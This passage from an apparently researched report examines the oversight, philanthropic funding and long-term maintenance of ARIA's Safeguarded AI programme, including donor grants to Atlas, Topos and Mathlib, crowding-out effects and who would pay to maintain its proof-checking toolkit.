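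Safeguarded AI has attracted much less protest than ARIA's climate experiments, and it has less outside oversight. The planned board for its machine-learning research was dropped along with that track. Anyone can request documents about the climate experiments, but there is no equivalent right for AI research, however dangerous it might be. DSIT's agreement committed ARIA to follow the rules on environmental information, and Democracy for Sale won a legal challenge in 2025 confirming that the agency must answer requests made under them.

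### When the people responsible leave

The director, chief executive and chair who were in post when Safeguarded AI began will all have left those posts by 7 November 2026, more than a year before the programme ends. After that, MPs who want to know why ARIA once backed gatekeepers will have to ask people who took over after the decision was made.

The chief executive must answer to the Public Accounts Committee for the agency's spending, whoever made the original choice. DSIT (2026) explains that in most cases the sponsoring department's most senior official also remains ultimately responsible to Parliament. But a new chief executive can't be blamed for a bad scientific decision that someone else made. ARIA's first formal review is not due until 2032, more than four years after the programme ends, and the department can hold an earlier one only if ARIA agrees.

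The agenda might also have ended when Dalrymple, who wrote it, stepped down as director. ARIA reduced that risk by choosing a successor who already knew the work, and ARPA-E's record suggests that changes of director can go well. Still, the programme has survived his departure better than his original aim has, though he had begun to change that aim himself. The Act protects ARIA from abolition for ten years but gives its programmes no such protection.

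### What a panel answers for

A peer-review panel would have made favouritism harder. Several people would have had to agree, members with conflicts could have stepped aside, and applicants would normally have received written comments. Because UKRI is subject to freedom of information law, outsiders could also have asked for some of the documents.

But no panel member has to defend the results. Reviewers are usually anonymous, and nobody asks them five years later why they rejected something that turned out to matter. A panel of a field's own experts is also unlikely to conclude that the field deserves less money. The overall pattern of spending can also arise without anyone intending it. The Public Accounts Committee points out that London, the South East and the East of England receive half of UKRI's money. This may be the sum of thousands of separate decisions that each looked reasonable.

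Dalrymple put his name to the Safeguarded AI thesis and publicly explained why he stopped the machine-learning competition, but he gave much less explanation of how he chose between applicants. ARIA could require each director to publish a short reason for every award and declare any past work with the team receiving it. This would not need a new law, and for the 22 theory projects it would have taken Dalrymple a few days.

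## What happened to philanthropic funding after ARIA stepped in, and who pays when the programme ends?

ARIA pays far more for guaranteed-safe AI than private donors ever did. But this is still an adoption rather than a hand-off, because in a hand-off donors can also withdraw. Here they can do that only if somebody keeps paying after Safeguarded AI finishes at the end of 2027, and there is no sign yet that any public body will.

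### What donors have paid for since February 2024

Private giving continued after ARIA published its first thesis. The nonprofit Atlas Computing had raised $2.07 million by about March 2026, according to Open Collective. One of its newer donors is Schmidt Sciences, the research charity of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The project it supports, described in Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono*, is an AI tool to draft, review and check formal specifications for computer code. Specifications are also one of the main difficulties in ARIA's programme.

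Jaan Tallinn also continued to support organisations connected to the original plan. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) both list awards to the Topos Institute. The 2025 list adds CORAL, the organisation through which Kosoy received her ARIA seed award.

Much larger sums went to a related field, the use of AI to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. *AI for Math Fund announcement* (Constantin, 2024) described a new $9.2 million fund that welcomed work on formal verification tools. The nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy runs the fund with XTX Markets, a trading firm, and its first round grew to $18 million. Renaissance Philanthropy (2025) then announced another $13.5 million. That announcement is dated 2025, but the year is probably a misprint because it invites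 applications until 30 March 2026. Alex Gerko, who founded XTX, separately gave $10 million for the proof language Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib (Renaissance Philanthropy, *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive 10m from XTX Markets founder Alex Gerko*).

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April 2024 | A donor-advised fund, very probably passing on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant | Atlas | $805,000 | Open Collective |
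| From May 2024 | Protocol Labs | Atlas | $250,000 | Open Collective |
| From July 2024 | Vanguard Charitable, for unnamed donors | Atlas | $170,000 | Open Collective |
| After ARIA's programme began | Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving | Atlas, to develop project proposals | $100,000 | Good Ventures |
| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn | AI Objectives Institute | $538,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
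| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn | Topos Institute | $213,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| From February 2025 | Schmidt Sciences | Atlas | $300,000 | Open Collective |
| From March 2025 | Silicon Valley Community Foundation | Atlas | $360,000 | Open Collective |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | Topos Institute | $220,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | CORAL | $140,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
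| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | ALTER | $82,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| 2025 | AI for Math Fund | 29 projects | $18 million | Renaissance Philanthropy |
| 2025 | Alex Gerko | Lean and Mathlib | $10 million | Renaissance Philanthropy |
| From February 2026 | Amazon | Atlas | $75,000 | Open Collective |
| March 2026 | AI for Math Fund | New grants and smaller projects | $13.5 million | Renaissance Philanthropy |

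Some of these rows may count the same money twice. Open Philanthropy could have paid Atlas through one of the donor-advised accounts, and the Topos Institute's *Supporters* lists Atlas among the institute's funders. Tallinn's awards were for general support, so only part of them may have gone to guaranteed-safe AI. The table may also omit some grants. No dated grant for this work is known from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, or to the Beneficial AI Foundation, a nonprofit in the field, but either could have given or received money without publishing the amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute another $20–40 million in its 2026 round, with results due this autumn.

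The mathematics grants total $41.5 million, close to the roughly £36 million that ARIA has advertised for tooling or moved to it. Most of the recipients want to prove theorems rather than make AI safe, but the two goals need some of the same software. For example, a Sheffield team has $1 million to build proof assistants that combine the versatility of language models with "extreme logical rigour", according to the University of Sheffield's *Sheffield to lead $1M project on AI-powered theorem proving*. Such an assistant could also help to prove properties of a firewall.

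### Did ARIA's money drive donors away?

Public money crowds out private donors when it causes them to give less to the same work. A donor may decide that their money is no longer needed, or an organisation with a public grant may stop looking for donations. Public money can also attract donors, which is called crowding in, for instance by paying to train people whom donors then want to support, or by showing that experts take an idea seriously.

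If ARIA had crowded out donors, the organisations it funded should have lost private support while similar organisations it didn't fund kept theirs. Evidence of crowding in would be new donors backing the teams ARIA chose, and it would be stronger if they gave ARIA's choice as a reason.

The change in private giving since ARIA's first thesis depends on whether Atlas's $2.07 million is counted. Before the thesis, the Topos Institute, the AI Objectives Institute and ALTER received about $1.6 million, mainly from Tallinn. Since then, the same three organisations and CORAL have received about $1.2 million from him, roughly a quarter less. With Atlas included, private giving has doubled, though over a longer period.

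Even a complete count would not be enough. The effect of ARIA on private giving is

giving with ARIA − giving if ARIA had never started the programme

and nobody can observe the second amount. The Topos Institute shows how much depends on a guess about it. Between 2024 and 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total recommendations rose from $19.0 million to $34.3 million, while the institute's award rose by only 3 per cent. If its award had kept pace with the total, it would have received about $385,000 instead of $220,000. ARIA might have crowded out the missing $165,000.

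However, the institute's support came almost entirely from one group of three recommenders. They were responsible for all of its 2024 award and $211,000 of its 2025 award, while the six recommenders in the main group contributed nothing in 2024 and $7,000 in 2025. If those three had lost interest, the institute might have received almost nothing, whether or not ARIA was involved.

AI became much better at proofs, which is a likelier explanation for the growth in mathematics funding than ARIA. ARIA cancelled its machine-learning track for the same reason. When Renaissance Philanthropy announced the extra $13.5 million, it pointed to the work of its first winners and did not mention ARIA. The largest payment to Atlas was already on its way in February 2024, so it cannot have been a response to how ARIA's programme went.

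Larger studies have found different effects in different settings. *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) estimated that a 1 per cent rise in US federal funding for a university field was associated with a rise of about 0.4 per cent in its funding from nonprofits. *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) studied more than 8,000 American charities and found that government grants reduced private donations by about three-quarters of the grant's value, almost entirely because the charities cut back their fundraising.

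That cause can be ruled out for Atlas, at least at the start. *Announcing Atlas Computing* states that Atlas had no ARIA money in 2024, and Miyazono was asking his supporters for introductions to donors. These records would not show the same effect among the university teams that ARIA did fund, because nobody publishes the grants that researchers decided not to apply for.

ARIA knows which shortlisted teams it turned down, so it could produce better evidence by comparing their later private funding with that of the teams it chose. The two groups would still differ in quality, but much less than Topos and Atlas do.

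### Who would maintain the toolkit?

ARIA had committed all its tooling money by May 2026. It expects others to build the most important applications after the programme ends, using the open-source toolkit. In the second thesis, Ammann writes that this would require maintenance, documentation, standards, governance and a community of contributors, but she leaves open who would provide them.

Neglect is especially damaging to software that checks proofs. The planned database will accept some changes only with a proof, but that protects users only if the proof checker is sound. If somebody finds a bug in 2029 that lets false proofs through, somebody will have to fix the checker, rerun it on every stored proof and warn the people who relied on the ones that fail. Otherwise, users won't know which of their certificates to believe.

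Models also go out of date. In the earlier grid example, the controller was safe if the largest power station supplied one gigawatt. If a new station supplies 1.4 gigawatts, losing it makes the frequency fall by 0.58 hertz before the batteries respond, which breaches the limit. The grid operator has an obvious reason to pay to update its own model, but nobody has as strong a reason to pay for the checker, because everybody shares it.

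The yearly cost need not be large. If ten engineers cost £150,000 each, a maintenance team would need £1.5 million a year, and ARIA's £59 million could have paid for it for 39 years. Permanence is what makes upkeep expensive. A donor who wanted to pay for the team indefinitely from investments yielding 4 per cent would need £37.5 million. (These staffing figures are invented, and ARIA has not published an estimate.)

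AI companies could easily afford this. They would want a fast checker to help train and test their models, and would probably care less about tools for epidemic models or for settling disagreements over acceptable risk. Companies often support the parts of open-source software that they use, and Amazon may be an early example here. Its first contribution to Atlas appears in the ledger in February 2026, the same month Miyazono reported that an Atlas researcher had started a project to formalise a code library from Amazon's cloud business. It isn't clear whether Amazon's $75,000 pays for that project.

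ARIA's default licence lets companies use the toolkit without paying, so each would like the others to pay for its upkeep. Suppose upkeep is worth £1 million a year to each of five companies. Together they would gain £5 million from spending £1.5 million, but no company would pay the whole bill alone. A neutral body could collect contributions from all of them. UK AISI's Alignment Project already pools contributions for research.

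Research councils are more likely to pay for new theory than for software maintenance. The Topos Institute has had grants from NSF and the US Air Force's research office as well as ARIA, so public agencies support the kind of mathematics behind the toolkit. But a panel comparing a new theorem with two years of bug fixes will probably prefer the theorem. Councils could avoid this by judging proposals for software maintenance separately.

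Security agencies would want software that resists attack and could become important users of the toolkit. In early 2024, Miyazono's contacts in US agencies, including the National Security Agency, seemed to think the main limit on AI-assisted verification was a shortage of skilled people, so an agency might be more willing to pay for training than for upkeep. An agency that also breaks into other countries' computers would be an awkward choice to run the toolkit, because it would have a reason to keep secret any flaw it found in the checker.

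Companies could also sell support for the toolkit or certificates produced with it. ARIA welcomes commercial use of its applications but worries that this could weaken the trust that makes a proof valuable. A company paid by software makers has a reason to accept a specification that is easy to meet, which would make its proofs less useful to everyone else.

Donors may have to resume funding when the programme ends, and Mathlib is the best precedent. Volunteers had built it into the world's largest library of computer-checked mathematics, but they could not keep up with reviewing new contributions. Part of Gerko's gift therefore pays for the Mathlib Initiative, which hires professional reviewers and builds software to help them. The AI for Math Fund is less suitable for this purpose because its latest grants last one or two years and are worth at most $1 million, enough to pay the ten engineers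 for about six months.

None of these payers would want to maintain everything. Companies will probably maintain the parts they need, but the shared checker will need a donor or a pooled fund. ARIA would do well to arrange this while its teams are still under contract, because the people who understand the code best will start looking for other jobs before the money runs out.

### What donors can do beside a public programme

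Donors can be most useful where ARIA is not spending. They already support one part of Dalrymple's original argument that ARIA has since put aside, the need for rival powers to check on each other. In 2024 Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson put $4.1 million into hardware for such checks, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). Such a chip might show that its owner had kept to an agreed limit on AI training without revealing what the owner had trained. The donors chose this work before ARIA decided that international agreement was unlikely to come in time, but their money matters more because of that decision. There is no sign that any donor has taken over funding for the cancelled demonstrations on electricity grids.

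Donors find it harder to fill gaps if the organisations they support move in the same direction as the public programme. By February 2026 Atlas had a new strategy of setting up organisations to make society more resilient to AI, and Miyazono had listed about twenty problems in cybersecurity alone. ARIA made resilience and cybersecurity priorities at around the same time. Atlas and ARIA may both have responded sensibly to the same advances in AI. Atlas also badly needed funders for whatever it did next, as its ledger showed $167,000 left, enough for about two months at its average rate of spending since April 2024.

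Independent evaluation is another good use of private money, and it has already influenced Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple cited METR's measurements when he explained the end of the machine-learning track. Tallinn, one of METR's donors, awarded it $204,000 in 2024 and up to $548,000 in 2025, so donors helped to pay for evidence that led a public funder to move £18 million. In ARIA's cybersecurity work, the red team has only a week for each round of attacks. A donor could pay a separate team to attack the finished systems for longer and publish whatever it found.

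Donors can also help find the next funder. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund began to offer some awards as matching pledges, which recipients get only if they raise money elsewhere. Principles of Intelligence, the nonprofit that Ammann founded, could claim up to $994,000 by raising the same amount from others before the end of June 2026. FAR AI, a safety research organisation, gets only 25 cents for each outside dollar, so it has to raise almost $2.9 million to claim its full $719,000. If some of those outside donors would have given anyway, the pledge brings in less new money than it appears to. A donor could offer to pay half of the toolkit's yearly upkeep if companies pay the rest.

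Finally, donors can keep researchers together between contracts. ARIA has marked Kosoy's theory project as closed, but CORAL has $140,000 from Tallinn, including $50,000 that the fund awarded before its main round finished. Advance payments like this could matter a great deal in 2027. If the fund keeps to this year's calendar, it will announce its main awards that autumn, only weeks before the last of ARIA's teams run out of money.
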